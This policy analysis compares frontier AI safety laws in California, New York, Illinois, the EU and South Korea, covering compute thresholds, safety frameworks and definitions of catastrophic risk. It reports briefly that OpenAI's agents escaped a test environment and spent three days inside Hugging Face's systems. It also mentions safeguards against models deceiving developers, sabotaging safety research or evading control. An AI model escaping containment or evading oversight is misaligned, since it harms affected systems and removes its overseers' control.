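The threshold of 10^26 training operations already excludes important models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of those models set new performance records, and Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms.

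The figure already includes reinforcement learning, so counting that later training does not change how it compares with the threshold. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, attributes this detail to a clarification by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. Another commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models had about 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens per active parameter, which by the usual estimate is 7.3 × 10^25 operations. He read Kaplan's statement as consistent with the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, being above the threshold.

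### Which duties lapse

"Most" leaves room for some Claude models above 10^26, and one is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer. Its revenue makes it a large one. But SB 53 attaches most of its duties to particular frontier models, so for a Claude model below the line Anthropic would not have to:

- publish a transparency report when it releases the model;
- cover the model in its safety framework;
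- send the state summaries of the risks from using the model internally;
- report a critical safety incident involving the model, though SB 53 encourages developers to do so.

SB 53's ban on misleading the public about catastrophic risk would also stop applying to that model, because the law defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model. Other laws against deception would still apply.

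Anthropic would still have to publish a framework for its larger models, follow it, and tell the truth about whether it does. If it chose to include its smaller models in that framework, the Attorney General might be able to fine it for breaking its own rules about them, but SB 53 is unclear on this.

The whistleblower protections would also remain in force. They are in California's Labor Code and have their own definition of catastrophic risk, which covers foundation models (general-purpose models of any size). An employee responsible for managing these risks could therefore still warn the Attorney General about a smaller Claude model.

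A rival that trained all its models with fewer than 10^26 operations would have none of these obligations, even if its best model were as capable as Anthropic's. Only California's general whistleblower law would protect its employees.

### Other places to draw the line

McCandlish said that Anthropic has since June 2026 recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 for large developers, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do, so the proposal is at least not obviously self-serving.

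McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and spent three days inside the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. McCandlish has no access to OpenAI's training figures, so his claim is weaker evidence than what Anthropic disclosed about its own models.

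The EU already uses a threshold of 10^25 training operations. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model above that threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but the developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is over the EU's threshold and about an eighth of the states'.

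A lower threshold also covers more harmless models. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that doubts there is a strong technical basis for any of these numbers, cited a projection by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. President Biden's 2023 executive order used 10^26, which no model on the market had reached at the time. The projection is too high if outsiders have overestimated other companies' computing as they did Anthropic's, but a threshold of 10^25 would still cover many more models than one of 10^26. Letting developers rebut the presumption exempts some of the harmless models and leaves the burden of proof with the developer, who knows the model best.

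A fixed computing threshold will not track the most advanced models for long, because newer models do not always take more computing than older ones. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported Epoch's estimate that OpenAI used less computing to pretrain GPT-5 than to pretrain the model before it. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

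Legislators could test models' capabilities directly instead of relying on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan published figures showing that loss can be a poor guide to capability. He was replying to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had suggested that laboratories use loss to set common limits on development. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a legal threshold based on loss could have covered GPT-4.5 and missed the more capable o3.

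If a law used capability tests to decide which models it covered, a developer would not know before training whether the law applied, because it cannot test a model that does not exist yet. Test results also depend on who runs the tests and how hard they try, and a developer that would take on legal duties if its model scored high has a reason not to try very hard. The law would also be somewhat circular, since it would require a careful risk assessment only after a fairly careful assessment had shown that the model was dangerous.

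Spending is easier to estimate before training starts, and auditors can check it against company accounts. The original RAISE Act set a minimum of $100 million in computing costs, which New York removed along with the distillation rule. But spending falls as methods improve, just as computing does, and companies can dispute which salaries and data centres count as AI development. The FRONTIER Act's spending tiers would still leave out the smaller Claude models, because a model must pass 10^26 operations to be a frontier model.

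An agency could instead name the models or developers. A recent executive order by President Trump set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models and left the director of the National Security Agency to define which models qualify, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. Such an official can use classified evidence and respond to a surprising model within weeks, but can also yield to lobbying or do nothing. Developers also cannot plan for the rules until the official decides which models are covered.

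A drafter could keep a compute threshold but apply the duties to companies instead of individual models. Once a developer had trained one frontier model, its framework, transparency reports and incident reports would have to cover every general-purpose model it released. This would have covered all of Anthropic's 2026 models without changing the threshold. It would also create a lot of paperwork about small models, and it would still miss a rival that never trained a model above the threshold.

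### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Under the state laws, developers have to look only for a "foreseeable and material risk" of a very large disaster. The laws set no numerical threshold for either adjective, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the earlier example, a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model would help kill 60 people, is a material risk. "Foreseeable" raises a different problem, because a developer that does little testing will foresee few risks and could use that as an excuse. Courts usually ask what a reasonable person would have foreseen, which would limit the excuse, but SB 53 does not specify whose foresight matters.

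The developer's work on the model must "materially contribute" to the harm. The model need not be the only cause, so the definition can still cover a risk when a terrorist commits the crime. How much help counts as material is less clear. A model that saves a competent chemist two weeks in a library has contributed something, but perhaps not enough to meet the definition.

The harm must also pass the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion in a single incident. SB 53 counts intangible property toward the $1 billion but excludes any fall in the value of shares. Lost business may not count either, since an attack that grounded an airline for a week could cost it a lot of money without damaging or taking any property.

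Each of the three kinds of conduct that SB 53 lists has edges of its own:

- **Expert-level help with weapons.** Help with ordinary explosives is outside this, however expert.
- **Cyberattacks and crimes without human oversight.** Murder generally requires a guilty state of mind, and it is unclear how a court would apply that to software. If an AI agent ran a chemical plant badly and killed 60 people by mistake, a human in its place might be guilty of manslaughter, which is not one of the listed crimes.
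- **Evading control.** No crime is necessary here, but SB 53 does not define control or evasion.

These categories leave a large gap for hacking. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to write malware, checks every step and shuts down enough hospital computers to kill 60 patients. Malware is not one of the listed weapons, people supervised the attack, and the model did as its users told it. The disaster would probably fall outside the definition, even though the Legislature's findings list AI-enabled hacking among the catastrophic dangers. The FRONTIER Act would close much of this gap by adding cyber weapons to the first category. It would also replace "expert-level" help with help that is "not otherwise publicly available", which is somewhat easier to check.

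SB 53 then excludes three things. The first is information already publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A recipe copied from a textbook is clearly excluded, but a model that assembles a recipe from 100 scattered papers probably gives its user something new. The second is lawful activity of the federal government, including lawful military operations. The third is harm caused by a model together with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. This last exclusion adds little to the main definition.

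Many serious harms never reach these thresholds. If an AI agent acting alone stole $20,000 from each of 100,000 people over a year, the losses would be $2 billion, but a court might treat the thefts as 100,000 incidents rather than as one. A chatbot that encouraged 200 people to kill themselves, one at a time, would also not be covered. Nor would discrimination, surveillance or political manipulation, unless they led to one of the listed disasters. The Center for Data Innovation thinks frontier laws should stay narrow and leave privacy and civil rights to other statutes, which usually regulate how people use a system. That division works only where the other statutes exist. The EU covers slightly more, since its code of practice for these models includes harmful manipulation among the systemic risks.

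The high figures are less of a problem in a duty to assess risk, because a developer looking for ways its model could kill 51 people will also notice many ways it could kill five. They are much more restrictive when a threat must reach them before officials can act. Anthropic has proposed a federal bill under which a judge could halt a model only if it posed an imminent threat of roughly this size, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reported.

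### Keeping the definitions current

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and annually after that, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer so that they still apply to models at the frontier and to well-resourced companies.

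The department must consider federal and international thresholds, and input from industry, academics, open-source developers and government. It must also consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A training compute threshold is simple and companies can apply it before training, but it is hard for outsiders to verify because laboratories usually keep their figures secret. Capability tests do poorly on all three criteria unless the state has its own trusted evaluators. Kaplan's disclosure, which came four weeks before the first deadline, is the kind of evidence the department has to assess.

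The review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so the department has no duty to look at the hacking gap. The review also produces only recommendations, and no California agency can change the thresholds itself. New California statutes normally take effect on the following 1 January, so a change the Legislature passed in 2027 would probably not apply until 2028.

New York's review starts later but is broader. From 1 January 2028, an office within the state's Department of Financial Services must report each year and recommend any updates to the act, which could include changes to its definition of catastrophic risk. The office can also make rules to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements. The act does not expressly allow the office to change the thresholds, and a developer could argue in court that changing them goes beyond implementing the act.

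The EU gives its executive more power. Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the European Commission amend the compute threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, for reasons such as improvements in algorithms and hardware. Such a power is contentious in the US. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi described an early analysis that condemned the FRONTIER Act because a regulator could change its thresholds, which critics feared would let the regulator use the bill against open-source developers.

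That fear looks misplaced, judging by the summary's wording. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could "increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule, which would release developers from the law, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. If better algorithms reduce the computing needed for capable models each year, the Under Secretary would have to ask Congress for a new statute to cover those models.

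## Requiring developers to publish a safety framework and follow it

A large frontier developer's main duty under SB 53 is to write its own safety rules and follow them. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires it to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework for its frontier models. Implementing a framework is slightly different from complying with it, because a company can hire the staff and build the tests its framework requires and still violate the framework by releasing one model a day before the tests finish.

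The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

1. using national and international standards and the industry's best practices;
2. setting thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. reducing the risks that its assessments find;
4. reviewing those assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
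5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report;
7. protecting the weights (parameters) of unreleased models from theft and tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing itself so that all this actually happens;
10. managing the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

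The state chose these headings but lets developers decide what to write under them. Although the California Legislature called for "standardized, and objective" reporting in finding (l), it standardized only the headings. For example, a developer must explain its approach to using outside assessors, but could probably comply by writing that it uses none.

### How a promise becomes enforceable

Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023 and that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. Before SB 53, a company that broke its framework risked embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit for deceiving its customers. SB 53 made it illegal for large developers to break their frameworks. The Attorney General has to prove what the developer promised and that it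 did something else, but not that the model was dangerous or that the promise was sensible.

So a developer can create small duties of result for itself under a law based on duties of conduct. If it promises to finish a certain test before every release, releasing a model without finishing it is a breach, however hard its staff tried.

Some developers have two safety documents, and SB 53 has no rule for this situation. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its requirements and kept the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. OpenAI's critics usually cite its *Preparedness Framework*, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* is the one with a definition of risk close to the statute's. A developer that breaks a promise found only in its voluntary policy has probably not broken its statutory framework, though lying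 about having kept the promise may violate the separate ban on false statements.

### "Approaches" and "handles"

New York copied California's list of ten matters almost word for word but changed what a framework must say about them. California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each matter, while the New York State Senate text requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one.

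Suppose a developer writes under the fifth heading, "We involve external experts where appropriate." That is a thin approach, but a Californian court might accept it. A New York court could find that the sentence lacks detail and does not explain how the company handles anything, because it leaves out who the experts are, when they see the model and what they test. New York's Attorney General could then seek a penalty for failure to publish a "compliant document", even if the developer had kept every promise in it. The word "handles" also suggests present practice, so a company that only hopes to find outside testers might have to admit that it has none yet.

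When a legislature copies a text but changes a phrase, courts often presume that it meant something by the change. That presumption would help New York's Attorney General. But the act does not define "in detail", and a judge may be reluctant to fine a company for providing too little detail when the act doesn't say how much is required. The state office that will administer the act could use its rule-making power to specify how much is enough.

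The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted form of SB 315, returns to California's wording and requires developers to describe how they "approach" the ten matters. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028, but most of the act starts a year earlier, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the same 2028 date for the framework.

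| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework describes | how the developer "approaches" ten matters | "in detail" how it "handles" them | how it "approaches" them |
| The duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Additions | None | An office that can make rules | Yearly audits; risk summaries that computers can read |

The Illinois act sets no separate date for transparency reports, so they seem to be due from 2027. Large developers must use these reports to summarise assessments made under a safety framework, but Illinois will not require that framework until 2028. Companies that already have a framework for California can use that one.

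Differences between the states may matter less than they appear to, because the largest developers will probably publish the same framework everywhere. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard. If developers do publish a single framework, New York's wording could determine how much detail Californians get.

### Updates, releases and false statements

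All three laws have nearly the same supporting rules. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so the developer can lawfully review the framework without changing it. A developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Nobody has to approve the change, and the laws set no standard for the justification.

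The 30-day deadline for publishing a changed framework runs from the date of the change, so a developer can act on the change before disclosing it. For example, a developer could drop its promise of outside testing on 1 March, release a model that no outsider has tested on 2 March, and publish the new framework on 31 March with the explanation that outside testing took too long. A court might hold that the previously published framework still bound the developer on 2 March, but the statutes do not settle the point.

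By the day it releases a model, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report that gives its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also include their risk summaries, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else they did to follow the framework for that model. Outsiders can then compare a company's commitments with its account of what it did. Developers can put all this in a system card, the technical document that many of them already publish with a new model. They do not have to publish a transparency report for a model used only inside the company, however powerful it is.

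Large developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. This ban and the one on false statements about catastrophic risk both exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A statement must meet both conditions, so an executive who sincerely repeats a claim that a quick check would have disproved is not protected. The exception covers only statements, so a developer that reasonably misreads its own framework may have a defence for announcing that it complied, but the exception does not excuse the breach itself.

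Developers can redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

### Why a vague promise is safer for the developer

Suppose two companies release similar models that no outsider has tested. In their frameworks, one had promised that an outside laboratory would test every model, and the other had promised to consider outside testing. The Attorney General can seek a fine from the first company but has no case against the second. Coglianese and Lazer's model predicts this problem when a law holds firms to plans they wrote themselves.

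A published safety framework can commit a developer to very little. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) analysed OpenAI's commitments in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* and reached the conclusion in their title. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* dismisses SB 53 as a law that yields "disclosure of intentions". SB 53 also requires developers to carry out the intentions they disclose, so this criticism goes slightly too far, but the law does not specify what those intentions must be.

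Precise promises are also easy to break by accident. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy in 2024, it admitted it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. The policy was voluntary, and the extension may have been a good decision. Under SB 53, missing the deadline would have been a violation, though perhaps too trivial for anyone to pursue, while doubling the interval would have been lawful.

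### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

An early dispute under SB 53 was about how to interpret an unclear promise. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats it as OpenAI's first model with High cybersecurity capability, the lower of the two danger levels in the company's Preparedness Framework. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. OpenAI was not certain that the model deserved the label, but could not rule it out and applied it as a precaution.

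When a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity, the framework calls for safeguards to stop it from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke California law by releasing the model without these safeguards.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous". The company said it had meant to require the safeguards only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that it had explained this in the system card. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute tests.

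Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

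OpenAI also treated two similar doubts differently. It could not rule out that the model was High in cybersecurity, so it treated the model as High. It also could not measure autonomy definitively, but it accepted its substitute tests and did not apply the safeguards. A framework that specified what to do when a test is inconclusive would have prevented much of this argument.

SB 53 does not specify who decides what an ambiguous framework means. If courts accept any plausible reading from the developer, ambiguity becomes a defence and companies have a reason to write ambiguously. Under an old rule of contract law, a court can resolve an ambiguity against the party that wrote it, and a legislature could add that rule to a frontier law in one sentence. It could also treat a clarification that narrows a commitment as a material change. OpenAI would then have had to publish an amended framework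 with a justification, not just a passage in a system card.

The dispute resumed in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had promised to halt further development of any model that reached Critical, the higher level, until it had specified adequate safeguards. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*, Nolan (2026) reports that several experts said the models appeared to have reached that level. But Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, acknowledged a loophole in the wording. The definition refers to exploiting unknown software flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face included the most severe kind. OpenAI did not answer questions about whether the models were Critical, and said it would publish a technical report after a review.

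### Anthropic gives up its commitment to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The commitment was always weaker than the promise to pause if necessary that most readers took it to be. Williams and Freund point to an escape clause in a footnote, which by the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

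Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the commitment. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it will not commit to carrying out the industry-wide measures on its own. For example, strong protection against governments stealing its models is now only a recommendation for the industry. The company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments". It kept its existing safeguards and began publishing regular reports on the overall risk from its models.

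Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the company could not meet the highest requirements alone. It said it could have defined the future safeguards to make compliance easy, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy. In April it clarified that it was still free to pause.

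California's SB 53 did not apply to the change, because the policy was voluntary. Even if the commitment had been in Anthropic's statutory framework, the law would not have prevented the change. Anthropic would have had to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, and it published both at once. Before SB 53 took effect, the company wrote that the law would stop such commitments from being "abandoned quietly", which is accurate, but the law still allows a company to abandon them publicly.

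The episode is weak evidence that legal penalties make companies promise less, since Anthropic did not give fear of a fine as a reason. But Williams and Freund describe a related problem, which is that a company has a reason to conclude that its model has not crossed a threshold if crossing it would force the company to stop or spend heavily. A penalty for breaking the promise would strengthen that reason. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic's candour was better than a promise it would not keep, but worried that other companies would use that candour as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

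### Making weak frameworks less attractive

SB 53's defenders can reply that published frameworks let people compare companies. Customers, journalists and rivals can see who promises less, and a company may strengthen its framework to avoid looking careless. The complaints about OpenAI came from outsiders who had read its documents. But comparison can also lead companies to weaken their frameworks to match the weakest one that still looks respectable, and frameworks are harder to compare when each company uses its own thresholds and terms.

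The duty to justify changes has a similar effect. Anthropic had to defend its reasoning in public, and Williams and Freund were able to criticise it for relying largely on self-reporting. A legislature could strengthen the duty by requiring publication 30 days before a change takes effect. Developers would then need an exemption for urgent changes that only add safeguards, and someone would have to decide which changes qualified.

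A law can do more by setting minimum content for the framework, and Anthropic's two documents provide some evidence of this. Version 3.0 of its voluntary policy no longer lists nuclear and radiological weapons among its risk categories. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, as Anthropic described it shortly before SB 53 took effect, covers both. The company may have thought those risks unlikely, but SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes them, so it had good reason to keep them in the document the law requires. Legislators could also use minimum content rules to require tests for particular dangers or a working means of shutting a model down.

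Finally, the state could set the standard itself. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it argued that regulators should be able to update the rules as technology changes. OpenAI had lobbied against the bill but said in August 2026 that the law should go further. An expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead over competitors. A state standard would stop a developer from choosing an easy target, but officials would face the measurement problem Anthropic described.

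### Rewriting one sentence

A drafter can test a framework by asking whether an outsider could tell if the company had kept a given promise. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework promises not to release models that reach High capability "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". OpenAI's leaders decide what is sufficient, with recommendations from an internal Safety Advisory Group. An outsider reading only the promise and the release announcement could not tell whether OpenAI had kept the promise.

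Here is a version for cybersecurity that an outsider could check. The numbers are only illustrations.

> We treat a model as High if it passes our published threshold on each of our three cybersecurity tests, or if we have not run all three on the version we intend to release. We will not release a High model until an outside laboratory, in which we have no financial interest, has made at least 1,000 attempts to get the model's help with the attacks listed in Annex A and has succeeded no more than 10 times. By the day of release we will publish the laboratory's name and its signed count of attempts and successes.

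| Question | Original sentence | Rewritten sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Those that OpenAI judges to be High | Those that pass three tests, or that missed one |
| What has to happen first? | OpenAI minimizes the risks "sufficiently" | A laboratory makes 1,000 attempts and succeeds at most 10 times |
| What would show a breach? | Probably only internal records | A missing or failing count on the day of release |

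The developer keeps its promise if the laboratory succeeds seven times and the developer publishes that count on release day. It breaks the promise if it releases the model after the laboratory succeeds 14 times, or before the laboratory has finished. A journalist could check this using the framework, the laboratory's count and the release date.

Whether the test catches a model that exceeds the limit depends on the number of attempts as well as the pass mark. Suppose the model helps with 5% of attempts, five times the permitted rate. If the laboratory made only 20 attempts, the chance of no successes would be 0.95^20, or about 36%, and the developer might release a model that should have failed. With 1,000 attempts, the laboratory would expect about 50 successes, and the model would almost certainly fail.

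A developer could still fill Annex A with easy cases, or redact it by arguing that publishing a list of attacks endangers the public. An auditor with access to the full text could judge the list, but most readers could not. Even so, a legislature could require this form without choosing any of the numbers, by making every commitment in a framework identify the models it covers, the action the developer will take, the deadline, and the record that will show whether the developer took it.

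## Requiring risk assessment and mitigation directly

SB 53 makes a large developer follow rules it wrote for itself, and those rules can be weak. Lawmakers can avoid this problem by writing a duty to assess and reduce risk into the statute. The developer then breaks the law if its safety work is inadequate, even if it followed its own framework. This is still a duty of conduct, so it doesn't guarantee a safe outcome.

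### Article 55 of the EU AI Act

Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), a law firm's chart, lists four duties for the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks;
- monitor, report and deal with serious incidents;
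- protect the model with an adequate level of cybersecurity.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Article 55, which imposes them, gives little detail about how much developers must do to comply. It requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art and adequate cybersecurity, but it doesn't specify how far developers must mitigate risks. Read literally, it would let a developer meet the duty to mitigate by reducing a large risk slightly.

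It is also unclear how far Article 55 covers models that a company never releases. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, explains that the act regulates only models placed on the EU market and excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before that. Yet Article 55 mentions risks from a model's development. A developer that will sell its model in the EU probably has to consider what could go wrong during training, while one that keeps its model internal can argue that the act does not apply. SB 53 is clearer because it requires a developer's framework to cover internal use.

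### The Code of Practice, step by step

The details are in a code that independent experts drafted for the Commission. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that signs and follows it has a recognised way to show that it complies with the act. In the Safety and Security chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out a process that a developer must complete at least once before placing a model on the market:

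1. **Identify the risks.** The developer lists risks that could stem from the model, using incident data and information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.
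2. **Analyse them.** It gathers outside evidence, tests the model, works out how the harm would unfold and estimates the risk. It keeps monitoring after release.
3. **Compare them with its acceptance criteria.** The developer has already divided each risk into tiers in its framework and explained which level it will accept.
4. **Mitigate.** If a risk is unacceptable, the developer adds safety or security measures and goes back to step 1.
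5. **Decide.** It may go ahead only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable.
6. **Report.** It sends the AI Office a report on the model, with its results and its reasons for going ahead.

Suppose a developer's framework treats a model's biological risk as unacceptable if novices using the model can complete more than 20% of a set of laboratory planning tasks. In testing, they complete 26%. The developer trains the model to refuse more requests and adds a filter. When it repeats the process, the novices complete 8%. The developer can now release the model, and the AI Office gets an account of both rounds.

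The developer must also give the AI Office its unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. In the framework, the developer must forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached. It must review the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has grounds to think the framework is failing, and record any time it did not follow the framework. Under SB 53, by contrast, an outsider usually has to discover that a developer has broken a promise.

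### Where the developer still decides

The Code specifies the steps but lets the developer choose the most important number, the limit. A rival could set its limit at 30% instead of 20% and release the original model, which scored 26%, without adding safeguards. The rival would have to justify its limit, and the AI Office could reject the justification, but officials would need enough expertise to argue that 30% is too high.

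Developers also choose when during training to run their lighter tests, how many scenarios are "appropriate", and which mitigations belong to each tier. Samwald and colleagues limit this freedom with a general principle that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. So a developer could not easily defend a test that its competitors had abandoned as useless. But the state of the art may be poor, so matching it does not show that a model is safe.

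Coglianese and Lazer's argument for management-based regulation also supports leaving the criteria to developers, who know their models best and work with technology that changes quickly. But developers also profit from the release. As a compromise, the Code lets the developer set the limit but requires it to explain the limit to a regulator. This is stronger than SB 53, which requires a developer to publish its thresholds but not to persuade anyone that they are sensible.

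Signing the Code does not prove that a developer has complied, because the Code itself states that following it is not conclusive evidence. Developers that refuse to sign must still comply with Article 55 and prove it in some other way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

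The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act postponed many rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring software, but kept the duties in Article 55 in place. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce those duties with fines.

### South Korea's single article

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, contains a much shorter version of these requirements. Article 32 applies to AI systems trained with more computing than a threshold set by decree. The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, as the American states do, and adds criteria about how advanced and how risky the system is. The company responsible must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, and set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety accidents. It must then send the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

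Like Article 55, the Korean article does not specify how far a company must reduce a risk. It does instruct the minister to publish details of how companies should carry out the duty, so the minister can tighten the requirements without a new statute or the industry's agreement. Until the minister publishes detailed instructions, however, a company can file a thin assessment and argue that it has complied. Enforcement is also lenient. A company risks a fine only if it ignores an order to correct the problem, the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

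### Two American clauses that did not survive

American legislators have twice tried to impose stricter requirements on frontier models. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety protocols reflecting a duty to take "reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that poses an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm (quoted in Choi, 2024, *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*), but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have gone further in one respect, by forbidding a large developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm" (New York State Senate, 2025, *Responsible AI safety and education act*). New York dropped this clause before the act took effect.

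In that version, critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage, caused by certain weapons or by serious crimes an AI model committed itself. Deployment included a company's own use of a model, except for training, development or testing. The Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction as well as a fine, and an injunction might have stopped a release before anyone was hurt.

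A duty of care concerns what the developer did, whereas New York's prohibition concerned the risk from the model. SB 1047 included both a duty of care and a similar prohibition, and a developer could comply with one while violating the other.

| | Has the developer breached a duty of reasonable care? | Has it breached a bar on unreasonable risk? |
|---|---|---|
| It tested carefully, missed a danger and released the model | No | Possibly |
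| It hardly tested, and the model turned out to be harmless | Yes | Probably not |

The first answer in the right-hand column is only "possibly" because New York's drafters borrowed some ideas from negligence law. If a criminal used the model to cause harm, that harm would count against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the crime was reasonably foreseeable, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented the crime.

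The main argument for a statutory duty of care is that ordinary negligence law applies too late. Choi gives the example of a driver who runs a red light without hitting anyone. The driver may get a ticket but has not committed negligence, because nobody was injured. Like the traffic law, a statutory duty can be enforced before anyone is hurt. Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, argued that SB 1047 was more modest than the liability rules in other industries because it covered only mass casualties or damage above $500 million.

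The main argument against requiring risk assessment and mitigation directly is that nobody has agreed on what careful AI development involves. Choi points out that lawyers have tried for years to define reasonable software development and failed, because programmers disagree about which practices are safer. He suggests judging AI developers as courts judge doctors, by whether they followed an established practice, even a minority one. This would make the duty more predictable, but it would also protect developers who followed a bad established practice. He sees some hope of agreement because the field is small and most companies use similar methods.

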